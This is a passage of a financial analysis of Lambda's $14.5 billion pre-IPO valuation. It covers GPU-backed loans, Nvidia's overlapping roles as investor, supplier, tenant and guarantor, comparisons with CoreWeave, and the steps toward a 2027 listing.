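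In August the contracts were also shorter than the loan. CoreWeave (2026) presented this as a sign that lenders trust the long-term value of GPUs, and said that shorter contracts often command higher prices. But if CoreWeave repays the loan evenly over five years, it will still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ends. Lenders would then depend on it renewing contracts or finding new customers, a risk that The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) also emphasizes.

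CoreWeave paid one percentage point more to borrow in August than in May, although both loans had the same ratings. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) treats the difference as the first market price for the risk that old chips will be hard to rent out. That reading is reasonable, but the number is rough. The August loan had a wider mix of customers, which should have made it cheaper, so the risk may have added more than a point. But loan investors were also becoming more cautious about AI that month, which would have made any risky loan more expensive.

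Lambda priced its term loan B two days after CoreWeave closed the August loan and paid 2.5 points less. Lambda's customer has investment-grade credit and a contract that matches the loan repayments, so Lambda's lenders should be much safer than CoreWeave's August lenders. They still depend on Lambda to keep the servers working, because even a customer with perfect credit can refuse to pay for machines that arrive late or fail too often. The lenders would then have to find another company to run the machines.

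The debt for the Texas site could be harder to sell. Microsoft and Nvidia have long records of large profits, while Anthropic is a young company with very large commitments to other suppliers. If lenders treated Anthropic like the customers behind CoreWeave's May loan, Lambda would pay an interest rate about 1.5 percentage points higher than on its term loan B. That would add about $150 million of interest in the first year on a loan of $10.1 billion, which is 80% of the chips' cost at GB300 prices. Lenders might also fund a smaller share of the cost. If they funded only 60%, Lambda would need $5 billion of equity for Texas alone, more than the whole round.

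## What does it mean that Nvidia is investor, supplier and customer?

Nvidia owns shares in Lambda, makes all the GPUs that Lambda rents out, and rents thousands of them back. It also reportedly holds the lease on the Texas building where Lambda will serve Anthropic. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, because a supplier's money goes to a customer and comes back as sales. The sums in Lambda's case differ enormously, and the share purchase is probably the smallest.

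### Nvidia's shares and Lambda's purchases

Nvidia bought shares in Lambda's $480 million Series D round in February 2025. The size of its stake is not public but is probably modest. The Series D investors together got about 19% of Lambda, if the $2.5 billion valuation included their money, and the next round diluted them. Even a 5% stake would be worth only $725 million at the October price. Nvidia earned about that much a day on average in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, when its net income was $65.3 billion.

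Far more money goes from Lambda to Nvidia than from Nvidia to Lambda. Lambda uses only Nvidia's GPUs, according to The Next Web, and Sacra says it also plans to install Nvidia's central processors and network switches. At GB300 prices, the equipment for Anthropic's site in Texas would cost $12.6 billion. Much of that would go to Nvidia, although other companies make parts of each server rack.

### What Nvidia pays to rent its own chips

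In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent 10,000 GPUs from Lambda for four years for $1.3 billion, and another 8,000 for $200 million. The hourly price of the larger deal is:

$1.3 billion ÷ (10,000 GPUs × 4 years × 8,760 hours) = $3.71 per GPU

The Next Web reports 18,000 servers instead of 18,000 GPUs, almost certainly by mistake. With eight GPUs in each server, Nvidia would be paying 46 cents an hour per GPU, less than half the cost of running a GB300.

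The smaller deal looks unusually cheap. Spread over four years, $200 million for 8,000 GPUs comes to 71 cents per GPU per hour, which would barely cover the cost of running an H100 and not the cost of buying it. No public source explains the difference, but the most likely reason is a shorter contract. $200 million would rent 8,000 GPUs for about nine months at $3.71 an hour, or for 20 months at $1.70, the middle of the range for one-year H100 contracts in October 2025.

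Whether Nvidia did Lambda a favor by paying $3.71 an hour depends on the type of chip, which is also not public. A few months later, in January 2026, Lambda's list price was $4.99 an hour for a B200 and $2.99 for an H100. If the chips were B200s or newer, Nvidia got a discount of at least 26% from list price, which is normal for a customer that rents 10,000 chips for four years. If they were H100s, it paid 24% more than list price. The newer chips seem more likely, given the price and the date.

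Nvidia rents chips that it makes. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said its cloud agreements and data center leases support its own research, including chip design, open AI models and self-driving software, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia's agreements with cloud companies rose from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha. Lambda's $1.5 billion is about 6% of the $26.0 billion.

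Nvidia could have kept the chips and run them itself. The table compares the two choices for one GPU, using the GB300's price of $75,000 and running cost of $10,000 a year.

| Over four years, per GPU | Nvidia sells it and rents it back | Nvidia keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Price Lambda pays | +$75,000 | – |
| Rent at $3.71 an hour | −$130,000 | – |
| Running costs | Lambda pays | −$40,000 |
| **Total, before the cost of making it** | **−$55,000** | **−$40,000** |
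| Sale Nvidia can report at the start | $75,000 | None |
| Owner after four years | Lambda | Nvidia |

Selling the chip and renting it back costs Nvidia $15,000 more and leaves Lambda with the old chip. But Nvidia gets $75,000 at the start, mostly from Lambda's lenders, and repays it through the rent, which is roughly like borrowing the price of the chip at 9% a year. Nvidia also doesn't have to find a building, and its young customer gets a contract that banks will lend against.

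Critics have a point about the row on reported sales. Nvidia uses the chip in both cases but reports a sale in only one. American accounting rules generally allow this if the supplier pays a fair price for a separate service. Anything it pays above that price reduces the revenue it can report.

### Which contract the August loan pays for

Neither CFi.CN nor The Next Web makes clear whether the Nvidia contract behind Lambda's $926 million loan for GB300s is the one from 2025.

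The loan looks too big for that contract. At $75,000 each, 10,000 GB300s cost $750 million, and lenders rarely provide more than the equipment costs. The rent would also be too low to repay the loan. After running costs, $1.3 billion of rent leaves about $900 million, but Lambda would owe its lenders about $1.08 billion including interest. Adding the other 8,000 chips doesn't help if they are also GB300s rented for four years, because they would cost more to run than the $200 million they bring in.

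The dates are less conclusive. The loan runs until the end of 2030, matching the customer's payment schedule. A four-year rental that began in late 2025 would end more than a year before the loan does, but one that began in late 2026 would end at about the same time.

So the loan probably funds a later contract or an expansion of the first. If it covers 80% of the cost, it pays for about 15,400 chips, which would bring in $2.0 billion over four years at $3.71 an hour. Nvidia's total commitments to Lambda could then reach $3.5 billion.

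The $1.3 billion contract alone is worth $325 million a year, or 22% of the revenue Lambda expects for 2026. A $2.0 billion contract would add $500 million a year once all its chips were running.

### What Nvidia has promised in Texas

The press often describes Anthropic's $35 billion contract with Lambda as backed by Nvidia. Nvidia's known support is for the building. Nobody has reported that Nvidia promised to pay if Anthropic doesn't, though the press's description could suggest it.

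Anthropic does not have an investment-grade credit rating, which makes it harder to obtain a large data center on its own. Nvidia's lease on the Hut 8 site in effect puts Nvidia's credit behind the deal, according to 董's *英伟达当“红娘”，Anthropic与“AI云”Lamda达成350亿美元“算力协议*, a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's report. Lambda also gets a site without finding one or signing a 15-year lease itself.

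| Promise | Who made it | Who can rely on it | When the money is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for the building | Nvidia, by press reports | Hut 8 and its lenders | Throughout the 15-year lease |
| Payment for using the building | Lambda | Nvidia | Not disclosed |
| Payment for computing power | Anthropic | Lambda and its lenders | Over six years, as the servers enter service |
| Cover for Anthropic's payments to Lambda | Nobody, as far as is known | – | – |

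As the tenant in Texas, Nvidia would be making a stronger commitment than a guarantor, because it would owe rent from the start, whether or not Lambda and Anthropic paid it anything. Hut 8 is also building data centers for Anthropic that will use Google's chips, and Google has given financial guarantees that help Hut 8 borrow for them. A guarantor normally pays only after someone else fails to.

On the terms of Hut 8's second lease, Nvidia would owe about $6.4 billion in rent for the nine years after Anthropic's contract ends. If Anthropic stopped paying earlier, Hut 8 would still get its rent from Nvidia, but Lambda would lose that income and might still have to repay loans on the chips.

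Nvidia does offer neoclouds more direct protection. In July 2026 it began promising to rent their unused GPU capacity at a fixed rate, according to *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (Gioino, 2026). Kress said in August that Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum share of a data center's capacity, which satisfies the banks, and takes a cut of the rental revenue above that level (Fortune, 2026).

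Suppose, using invented rates, that a neocloud has 10,000 GPUs and Nvidia guarantees payment for half of the hours at $3.00 per GPU-hour. If other customers take only 30% of the hours, Nvidia pays for another 20%, or about $53 million a year. If they take 90% at $4.00, Nvidia pays nothing and collects a share of the revenue from the 40% of hours above the guaranteed half. A 10% share would be worth about $14 million a year. Lenders value such a guarantee because it gives the neocloud income when demand is weak.

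It is unclear whether Lambda has such protection in Texas. 董 reports that Nvidia offered credit support to neoclouds including Lambda, but that nobody has disclosed whether Lambda must share its revenue from the site. The Journal also reported that Nvidia had paused some deals under the program. Nvidia denied pausing the program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The article also described a report that Nvidia had limited cloud providers to customers it approved. Such a condition would let Nvidia restrict whom a neocloud could serve, even when the neocloud needed to replace its original customer quickly.

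### How much Nvidia has committed across the industry

Lambda accounts for a small part of Nvidia's financing of its customers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* added up what Nvidia had disclosed by its July 2026 quarter. Parekh lists two main parts, $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of direct investment in AI cloud companies. Nvidia's guarantees that quarter came to $108.5 billion, so the table is based on the assumption that the rest of the $164.5 billion is other kinds of commitments.

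| Type of support | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI cloud companies | Over $7 billion | When it invests |
| Promises to rent capacity, and other commitments | About $56 billion | As each contract requires |
| Guarantees | Up to $108.5 billion | Only if a partner defaults |
| **Total** | **About $171.5 billion** | |

By October 25 the guarantees had risen to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Up to $105 billion of that is for a single data center campus in Ohio for OpenAI, which is not a neocloud. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. If the July figure already included this guarantee, as its size suggests, only about $66 billion of The Information's roughly $170 billion total was for neoclouds and other customers, so it is misleading to describe the whole total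 as being for neoclouds.

These are also upper limits. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, 2026), but this is weak evidence of safety because the support takes effect gradually as sites are built. The Ohio guarantee applies only once the financing, land, power and computing equipment are being put in place (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026).

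Nvidia has joined six financial institutions in a $500 billion lending platform and may cover up to $125 billion of it, according to Gioino. Blackstone, a reported lead investor in Lambda's new round, is also part of the platform.

Kress told analysts in August that the risk is limited, because Nvidia could move the chips to other customers and its commitments would not all fall due at once. Nvidia could afford to pay today, since $118 billion is less than six months of its profit. But many partners would probably default together only in a slump, when Nvidia would be selling fewer chips and would struggle to find new users for the old ones.

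### Does this make demand look larger than it is?

Critics object that some of Nvidia's sales happen only because Nvidia helped pay for them. A small investment can support a large order, because lenders may add $4 for every $1 of equity. Investors may then treat rising chip sales and a growing neocloud as two separate signs of strong demand.

Nvidia's accounts partly support this. Customers other than hyperscalers, a group that includes neoclouds, provided about 45% of its data center revenue in the July quarter, and their spending had more than doubled in a year. Hyperscale revenue grew 13% over the previous quarter, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), while Tunguz (2026) calculated 25% growth for everyone else. Growth was therefore faster in the group that gets much of Nvidia's help, although that group also includes large companies and others that need none. Tunguz also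 found that Nvidia's customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45. At Nvidia's level of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of additional credit.

Poor disclosure makes the problem worse. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June 2026 that such deals are "typically poorly disclosed" and that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once, The Next Web reported. Lambda took out its recent loans through separate companies, which makes double pledging less likely, but outsiders can't check how its agreements with Nvidia relate to each other.

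Defenders of such deals reply that suppliers have always helped customers to pay. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and this creates no false demand as long as the buyers drive the cars and repay the loans. Dina similarly argues that a supplier's stake in its customers is a problem only if the underlying demand is not real, and adds that investors disagree about how much of it is real. But telephone equipment makers such as Lucent also lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s, and lost a great deal of money when those customers failed.

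Nvidia could account for a larger share of Lambda's 2026 revenue than of its backlog. Its $1.3 billion contract could provide more than a fifth of that revenue, and a larger GB300 contract would raise the share. Even $3.5 billion of commitments is only 7% of Lambda's $50 billion backlog. Most of the backlog comes from Anthropic, and neither Microsoft nor Hudson River Trading needs Nvidia's money to pay its bills.

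Anthropic is a harder case because Nvidia owns some of its shares. Nvidia's money can therefore go to Anthropic, then to Lambda as rent, and back to Nvidia for chips. But Anthropic's customers already pay it enough to cover a large amount of computing power, though perhaps not enough to cover all its agreements later.

Demand for Lambda's chips in 2026 looks mostly real, because Lambda could hardly have raised its hourly prices so sharply if Nvidia had been the only eager customer. The greater risk is oversupply. Nvidia's promises let neoclouds build data centers that lenders would otherwise refuse to fund. Many of these will open in 2027 and 2028, and their capacity could exceed demand even if demand keeps growing.

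### What would settle the argument

Lambda's IPO prospectus should provide the best evidence. American rules require a listed company to report how much of its revenue comes from each customer that accounts for 10% or more. If Nvidia's share of revenue falls as Lambda grows, the rental will look like help for a young company. If that share stays at a fifth or more while total revenue doubles, Nvidia will be paying for much of the growth.

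The prospectus might also reveal which chips Nvidia rents. If Nvidia pays well above the market rate for them, that would suggest a subsidy, especially if it leaves them idle. Heavy use at an ordinary price would support Kress's explanation that Nvidia needs the chips for research.

The strongest evidence of demand will come when contracts end. A customer that renews at the market price, without help from Nvidia, clearly wants the chips. Payments under Nvidia's capacity promises would suggest weak demand, because they would mean that neoclouds could not find enough customers even with Nvidia's help. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing faster than its computing bills, a growing share of the money going around the circle will come from people who use Claude.

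### What Lambda would lose without Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after a personal scandal. CoreWeave's shares fell about 9% that day and Nebius' fell 16%. Joe Kaiser, an investor in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that neoclouds would be at risk if lenders began to value Nvidia's guarantees less. The board reinstated Huang on November 23 (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*).

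The share prices are not very good evidence, because CoreWeave had risen 25% the day before and Nebius also published a weak forecast. A signed guarantee binds Nvidia regardless of who runs the company, but a new chief executive could change how many more promises it makes. Kress, who ran Nvidia in Huang's absence, said it would look very carefully at which companies it helped to finance.

Nvidia can't easily withdraw what it has already given Lambda. The money it paid for shares belongs to Lambda, and selling the shares to someone else would not take cash out of the company. The rental contracts run for years, and the lease in Texas runs for 15. If Nvidia stopped making new commitments, the effect on Lambda would be gradual, as rentals ended without renewal and landlords asked for more security on new sites. Without a tenant like Nvidia, Lambda would need to take on the next 15-year lease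 itself, at about $9.8 billion for a building the size of the one for Anthropic.

According to Parekh, Nvidia now offers neoclouds credit support for shorter periods, in exchange for a smaller share of their revenue. If the support ends before the loan does, lenders take more of the risk in the final years, when the chips are oldest. Nvidia's backing also doesn't guarantee that a company can list. In June 2026 it agreed to support Firmus' purchase of about $15 billion of server racks, but Firmus still had to cancel its stock market listing in October because investors wouldn't pay the price.

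Losing access to new chips would be much worse. If Nvidia sent fewer chips or sent them late, Lambda could not fill its buildings on time, however much money it had raised. It could try to buy from AMD or another maker, but it would have to redesign its clusters, and many customers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software. For this reason, Kaiser expects Nvidia to continue to dominate AI training for at least two or three years. A customer under contract for Nvidia chips could also refuse a substitute.

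Nvidia has a strong reason to prevent that. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are all designing their own chips, while neoclouds are customers that depend on Nvidia. But Nvidia needs neoclouds as a group far more than it needs Lambda. It can send its chips to CoreWeave, Nebius or Nscale instead, while Lambda has no second supplier, so Nvidia has the stronger position when the two negotiate prices, delivery dates or a share of Lambda's revenue.

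## Is $14.5 billion a high price?

At $14.5 billion, Lambda's existing shares cost 9.7 times the $1.5 billion of revenue the company expects for 2026. In early December, the shares of CoreWeave, its larger listed rival, cost about twice CoreWeave's expected revenue. Much of that gap exists because CoreWeave has borrowed far more than Lambda relative to its size. Most of the rest depends on how much a buyer will pay now for contracts Lambda has signed but not yet started to deliver.

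### The price against revenue and orders

Investors usually judge a profitable company by its price relative to yearly profit. Lambda has been making losses, so they have to divide its price by revenue or backlog instead, which gives a multiple. The table uses both valuations because PYMNTS's *Lambda Targets $14.5 Billion Valuation in Final Pre-IPO Round* (2026) also describes the $14.5 billion as excluding the new money.

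| Price divided by | Pre-money, $14.5 billion | Post-money, $18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 revenue, $1.5 billion | 9.7 | 12.3 |
| Backlog, $50 billion | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Backlog without Anthropic, $15 billion | 0.97 | 1.23 |

The pre-money valuation of $14.5 billion is the better one to compare with 2026 revenue, because the new $4 billion will add almost no revenue this year. Both revenue multiples are slightly too high, since Lambda forecasts "over" $1.5 billion and its sales are rising. If sales reach an annual pace of $2.1 billion by the end of the year, the pre-money valuation will be 6.9 times that pace.

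The price works out at 29 cents for each dollar of orders, and most of that dollar goes on chips, buildings and interest. In the earlier GB300 example, the chip's owner makes 19 cents of profit per dollar of rent if customers rent it for 90% of the hours over six years, and 27 cents if they pay for every hour. On a $50 billion backlog, that comes to between $9.5 billion and $13.6 billion, spread over years and before head office costs and tax. Both amounts are below $14.5 billion, so even if Lambda delivers every order at those margins, the price only makes sense if the company also wins renewals or new contracts.

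### Counting the debt

Suppose two companies each own $10 billion of servers and take in $4 billion a year. The first has no debt, and the second borrowed $8 billion to buy its servers. If the servers are worth what they cost, the first company's shares are worth $10 billion, or 2.5 times revenue, and the second's are worth $2 billion, or 0.5 times revenue. The second looks five times cheaper, although a buyer of the whole business would get the same servers and would have to take on the $8 billion of debt. Enterprise value corrects for this:

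enterprise value = value of the shares + debt − cash

Both companies then come to $10 billion. For the same reason, Lambda's enterprise value is the same whether you start from the pre-money or post-money figure. The $4 billion of new money adds equally to the value of the shares and the cash, so it cancels out.

Lambda has not said how much of its loans it has drawn or how much cash it holds, so only a range is possible. The low estimate assumes that it has drawn about $1 billion for Microsoft's chips and nothing from its JPMorgan facility, and that it holds as much cash as it raised in November 2025. The high estimate assumes that it has drawn all of its loans and spent most of its cash.

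| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | $14.5 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Term loan B | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Short-dated debt and October loan | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| JPMorgan facility | – | $1.0 billion |
| Macquarie loan and convertible notes | – | $0.9 billion |
| Cash (assumption) | −$1.5 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| **Enterprise value** | **$14.9 billion** | **$19.0 billion** |

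That is 9.9 to 12.7 times 2026 revenue. The top of the range is probably too high, because the October loan may replace the short-term debt and the $14.5 billion may already count the notes as shares. Neither figure includes the rent Lambda has committed to pay.

### How CoreWeave compares

Lambda competes with CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and IREN, as 金融界 noted in August. CoreWeave is the most useful comparison because it rents out Nvidia chips under long contracts, finances them with the same kinds of loans Lambda uses, and publishes its accounts. IREN began as a bitcoin miner, and Nscale is only now going public.

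CoreWeave's revenue forecast, backlog and debt come from its third-quarter results, as reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). The value of its shares is an estimate. CoreWeave lost $709 million in the quarter, or $1.27 a share, which implies about 558 million shares. They closed at about $48 on December 4, according to *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* (Stanciuc, 2026). The cash figure, from *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Cash Covers Only 16 Cents Per Dollar Of Debt* (Prior, 2026), is a quarter older than the rest. Each extra $1 billion of cash would lower CoreWeave's revenue multiple by less than 0.1.

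| | Lambda | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue expected for 2026 | Over $1.5 billion | $13.0 to $13.3 billion |
| Backlog, September 2026 | $50 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Value of the shares | $14.5 billion | About $26.8 billion |
| Debt | $1.9 to $4.8 billion (estimate) | $46.9 billion |
| Cash | $0.3 to $1.5 billion (assumption) | $5.5 billion |
| Enterprise value | $14.9 to $19.0 billion | About $68 billion |
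| Shares ÷ revenue | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| Enterprise value ÷ revenue | 9.9 to 12.7 | 5.2 |
| Enterprise value ÷ backlog | 0.30 to 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Backlog ÷ revenue | 33 | 10 |

With debt included, Lambda costs roughly twice as much as CoreWeave per dollar of revenue, instead of five times as much. It is cheaper than CoreWeave per dollar of backlog. At CoreWeave's revenue multiple, Lambda's shares would be worth $3.3 billion to $7.4 billion after subtracting Lambda's debt. At CoreWeave's backlog multiple, they would be worth $21 billion to $25 billion.

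The backlog measure makes Lambda look too cheap. CoreWeave's enterprise value already includes the tens of billions it has borrowed and spent on equipment to serve its orders, while Lambda has probably not yet paid for most of the chips it needs in Texas. Adding $12.6 billion for those chips, at GB300 prices, would raise Lambda's multiple to between 0.55 and 0.63, above CoreWeave's. But CoreWeave also has a lot left to build, with more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract at the end of September and only about 1.7 gigawatts running, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A fair adjustment would add CoreWeave's remaining costs too, so the backlog comparison is weak evidence of whether Lambda's price is high.

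Lambda's higher revenue multiple has a basis in its orders, which are 33 times its yearly revenue, compared with ten times for CoreWeave. If both companies fill their orders, Lambda will grow much faster, but that growth depends mainly on one building and one customer.

The market has also moved since the Wall Street Journal reported Lambda's price on October 6. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that by November 10 CoreWeave's shares had lost more than 40% in about a month, as investors worried that rising interest rates were making capital harder to get. Even at the $109 a share that the trading firm Jane Street paid in April, CoreWeave's enterprise value with its current debt would be only 7.8 times its 2026 revenue. So Lambda's price looked high even against a much stronger market. If Blackstone and Coatue had not signed by December,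 they had good reason to ask for a lower price.

On December 7 Jane Street agreed to put another $3 billion into CoreWeave at $60 a share, 25% above the last closing price. With every share it also gets a warrant, which is a right to buy another share later at $95. If each warrant is worth $12, Jane Street is paying only the market price for the shares, so the $60 price may not signal extra confidence in CoreWeave.

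Nebius and CoreWeave both made a small profit from renting out chips but lost money after paying interest. Nebius' third-quarter operating profit was $50.4 million on revenue of $980.8 million, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期* (2026), a margin of about 5%. CoreWeave's margin was about 6%. Interest equalled 11% of Nebius' revenue and 23% of CoreWeave's. Lambda has less debt than CoreWeave for now, but if it borrows for Texas as planned, its interest bill will be closer to CoreWeave's.

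Modal, an American company that investors valued at $15.75 billion in October 2026, is close to Lambda in price but a weaker comparison. It sells software that runs developers' programs on GPUs and bills them by the second, which is closer to the Inference API that Lambda closed in 2025 than to the business Lambda kept. Modal mostly rents its GPUs from cloud companies, so it can grow without first buying large numbers of them, and it would have fewer loans and old servers if demand fell. Investors can reasonably pay more for a dollar of Modal's revenue than for a dollar of Lambda's.

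### What the shares could be worth at the end of 2028

A simple model shows how the Texas site could affect Lambda's share price. It values Lambda at the end of 2028 based on the revenue investors then expect for 2029. In the first case, Anthropic's capacity is at full size and earning revenue throughout 2028. In the second, it arrives a year late or is only half the expected size.

| Assumption | Amount | Basis |
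|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's payments per year | $5.8 billion | Reported contract, spread evenly |
| Other revenue per year | $3.0 billion | Other $15 billion of orders over five years |
| Running costs in Texas | 32% of the rent | GB300 example |
| Chips for Texas | $12.6 billion, 80% borrowed at 8% | GB300 prices |
| Other debt, less cash | $3.0 billion | Assumption |
| Enterprise value | 4 times next year's revenue | Assumption |
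| Number of shares | 234 million | 183 million now, plus $4 billion of new shares at $79 |

If the site is full in 2028, it brings in $4.0 billion after running costs. Lambda starts the year owing $10.1 billion on the chips and adds $0.8 billion of interest. If it uses all the cash from the site to pay down this debt, it owes $6.9 billion on the chips at the end of the year. Adding the other $3.0 billion brings net debt to $9.9 billion. If the site is a year late and the chips sit idle, net debt is $13.9 billion. The half-size case assumes that Lambda buys only half the chips.

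| Case | Enterprise value | Debt less cash | Value of the shares | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | $35.3 billion | $9.9 billion | $25.4 billion | $109 |
| A year late | $35.3 billion | $13.9 billion | $21.4 billion | $92 |
| Half the size | $23.7 billion | $6.5 billion | $17.2 billion | $74 |
| On time, chips cost 50% more | $35.3 billion | $16.7 billion | $18.6 billion | $80 |
| On time, 3 times revenue | $26.5 billion | $9.9 billion | $16.6 billion | $71 |
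| On time, 5 times revenue | $44.2 billion | $9.9 billion | $34.3 billion | $147 |

The share value depends most on the multiple. Lowering it from four to three takes $38 off each share, slightly more than losing half the Anthropic contract would and more than twice as much as a year's delay. Debt magnifies the effect because the company owes its lenders the same amount even when its value falls. A 25% drop in enterprise value therefore becomes a 35% drop in the value of the shares.

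Four is also a fairly generous multiple. At the end of 2028 the Anthropic contract would have five years left, and 68% of five years' rent is 3.4 times one year's rent. Discounting the later payments at 10% a year brings that down to 2.6. To justify a multiple of four, investors would have to expect Lambda to find good customers for the chips after 2033, or to keep signing profitable contracts.

In the model, a delay reduces the value of the shares the least, but only because Anthropic is assumed to wait. If Anthropic used the delay to cancel or to negotiate a lower price, the shares would lose much more. A delay is also a realistic possibility. Nebius beat third-quarter revenue expectations but still had trouble with late sites, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026), and its full-year revenue forecast disappointed investors. If Anthropic is taking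 the second phase of Beacon Point, due in 2028, the "year late" row may even be close to Lambda's plan, and Lambda could buy the chips later and avoid some of the interest.

A rise from $79 to $109 in two years is a return of about 17% a year. Some of CoreWeave's bonds recently yielded more than 16%, Wheatley reported, and bondholders are paid before shareholders. Lambda has less debt, so its shares may be less risky than CoreWeave's. Even so, 17% is a low return for an investment that needs everything to go right to earn it. The model also leaves out head office costs, taxes and new shares for employees, all of which would lower the return.

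### The arguments for and against

The first argument for paying $14.5 billion is that rental prices for old chips have risen. According to CoreWeave's managers, the company's prices rose by about a quarter in July and another 10% by the end of September. Its A100 and H100 chips cost 30% to 50% more to rent than in the second quarter. Global Data Center Hub argues that if these increases last, they weaken the main argument against GPU clouds, that older chips quickly stop earning money. The increases matter even more for Lambda's price, because Lambda needs income from its chips after the current contracts end.

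Customers may also pay for some of Lambda's growth. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the three months after its November results. If Anthropic paid 10% of its contract in advance, Lambda would get $3.5 billion, almost as much as the funding round, without issuing new shares. Lambda would still have to deliver the computing power later, and Anthropic might want a discount.

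If Lambda also matched the GB300 example's 29% margin before interest, it would earn about $2.5 billion on $8.8 billion of revenue. Interest on $13 billion of debt would take about $1 billion, leaving $1.5 billion before tax. The post-money valuation would then be about 12 times yearly pre-tax profit, which is not expensive for a growing company.

CoreWeave's results are the best evidence against that margin. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay, was 10.4% in the third quarter. On $8.8 billion of revenue, the same margin would give Lambda about $0.9 billion in adjusted operating profit, not enough to pay the interest. Global Data Center Hub says part of CoreWeave's improvement came from high prices on short contracts while supply was scarce, and that those prices will end when supply catches up. Lambda would benefit less from such prices because its contracts are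 long. Dina quotes an analyst who calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business", even after its quarterly revenue rose 168%.

Shareholders would do worse if, as Jim Chanos estimates, these deals return 5% to 8% before tax and interest. CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% a year on its debt. A company that borrows at that rate to buy chips earns almost nothing for its owners on the borrowed money if the chips return 8%, and loses money if they return 5%. Lambda's investment-grade loans are cheaper, at around 7%, but on Chanos' numbers that would leave a return of about one percentage point at best, far too little to support a $14.5 billion price.

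## What must happen before Lambda can list in 2027?

Before Lambda's shares can trade, auditors have to approve its accounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission has to review its prospectus, and enough investors have to accept the price. Lambda hired banks in 2025 and changed its chief executive in 2026. As of early December 2026, it had not announced a filing with the commission, and there was no sign of one in the press.

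### How the date has moved

Lambda has planned to list since at least April 2025, when an ION Analytics news service reported that the company wanted to do so in 2026. A later ION Analytics story, *Lambda Labs finalizing crossover round before IPO*, repeated the target and linked it to the strong performance of CoreWeave, which had gone public in March 2025.

| Reported in | Expected listing |
|---|---|
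| April 2025 | 2026 |
| August 2025 | As early as 2025, by Bloomberg's account |
| September 2025 | As soon as the first half of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
| August and October 2026 | 2027 |

Lambda has not publicly explained the delay and declined to comment. The market was poor when the first-half target slipped. In late 2025, Newcomer's *The 2026 IPO Boom Is Already Off* called falling share prices "very bad news" for neoclouds that hoped to list, and named Lambda among them. But Lambda's accounts or management may equally have been unready.

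The current target is no firmer. 东方财富网 reports that it depends on Lambda's preparations and on the market, and Dina warned in August that a listing planned for 2027 could easily slip to 2028.

The convertible notes reported in January 2026 carried penalties if Lambda did not list within a year. If the notes closed on February 3, 2026, as StartupIntros reports, that year ends in early February 2027. To list by then, Lambda would have to publish its prospectus in the first days of January. Unless it has already sent the regulator a confidential draft, it will almost certainly miss the date. The size of the penalties is not public.

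### Banks and managers

By September 2025, Lambda had hired Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Citi for its IPO, according to Pau and Mascarenhas in *Nvidia-Backed Cloud Provider Lambda Hires Banks for IPO*. Banks in this role, called underwriters, help write the prospectus, find buyers, and usually buy the new shares from the company and resell them at once. No later report suggests that Lambda has replaced any of the three.

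JPMorgan has a second interest in the IPO because it also backs Lambda's $1 billion credit facility and arranged the short-term debt for Microsoft's chips. If Lambda used IPO proceeds to repay a JPMorgan loan, the bank would earn a fee and get its money back from the same sale. This arrangement is common and legal, but the prospectus would have to disclose it.

In May 2026 Michel Combes replaced Stephen Balaban as chief executive, and Balaban became chief technology officer. Combes had already run two listed companies, the telecom equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent and the American phone company Sprint. 东方财富网 says this and other personnel changes since the spring, which it doesn't name, appear to prepare Lambda for public investors. Combes' experience would help with a listing even if Lambda didn't hire him for that reason, because the chief executive of a listed company has to certify its accounts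 personally and answer analysts' questions every quarter.

### From audited accounts to trading

The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), checks whether a prospectus contains the information investors need, but does not judge whether the shares are worth the price.

| Step | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An outside accounting firm checks two or three years of results | Several months |
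| Confidential draft | Lambda sends the SEC a prospectus that the public cannot see | – |
| Comments | SEC staff send questions, and Lambda revises the draft | About four weeks for the first set, then further rounds |
| Public prospectus | Everyone can read the filing | At least 15 days before the investor meetings |
| Investor meetings | Managers present the company, and the banks collect orders | One to two weeks |
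| Pricing | Lambda and its banks fix the price, and trading starts the next day | One evening |
| Lock-up | Existing holders may not sell | Usually 180 days |

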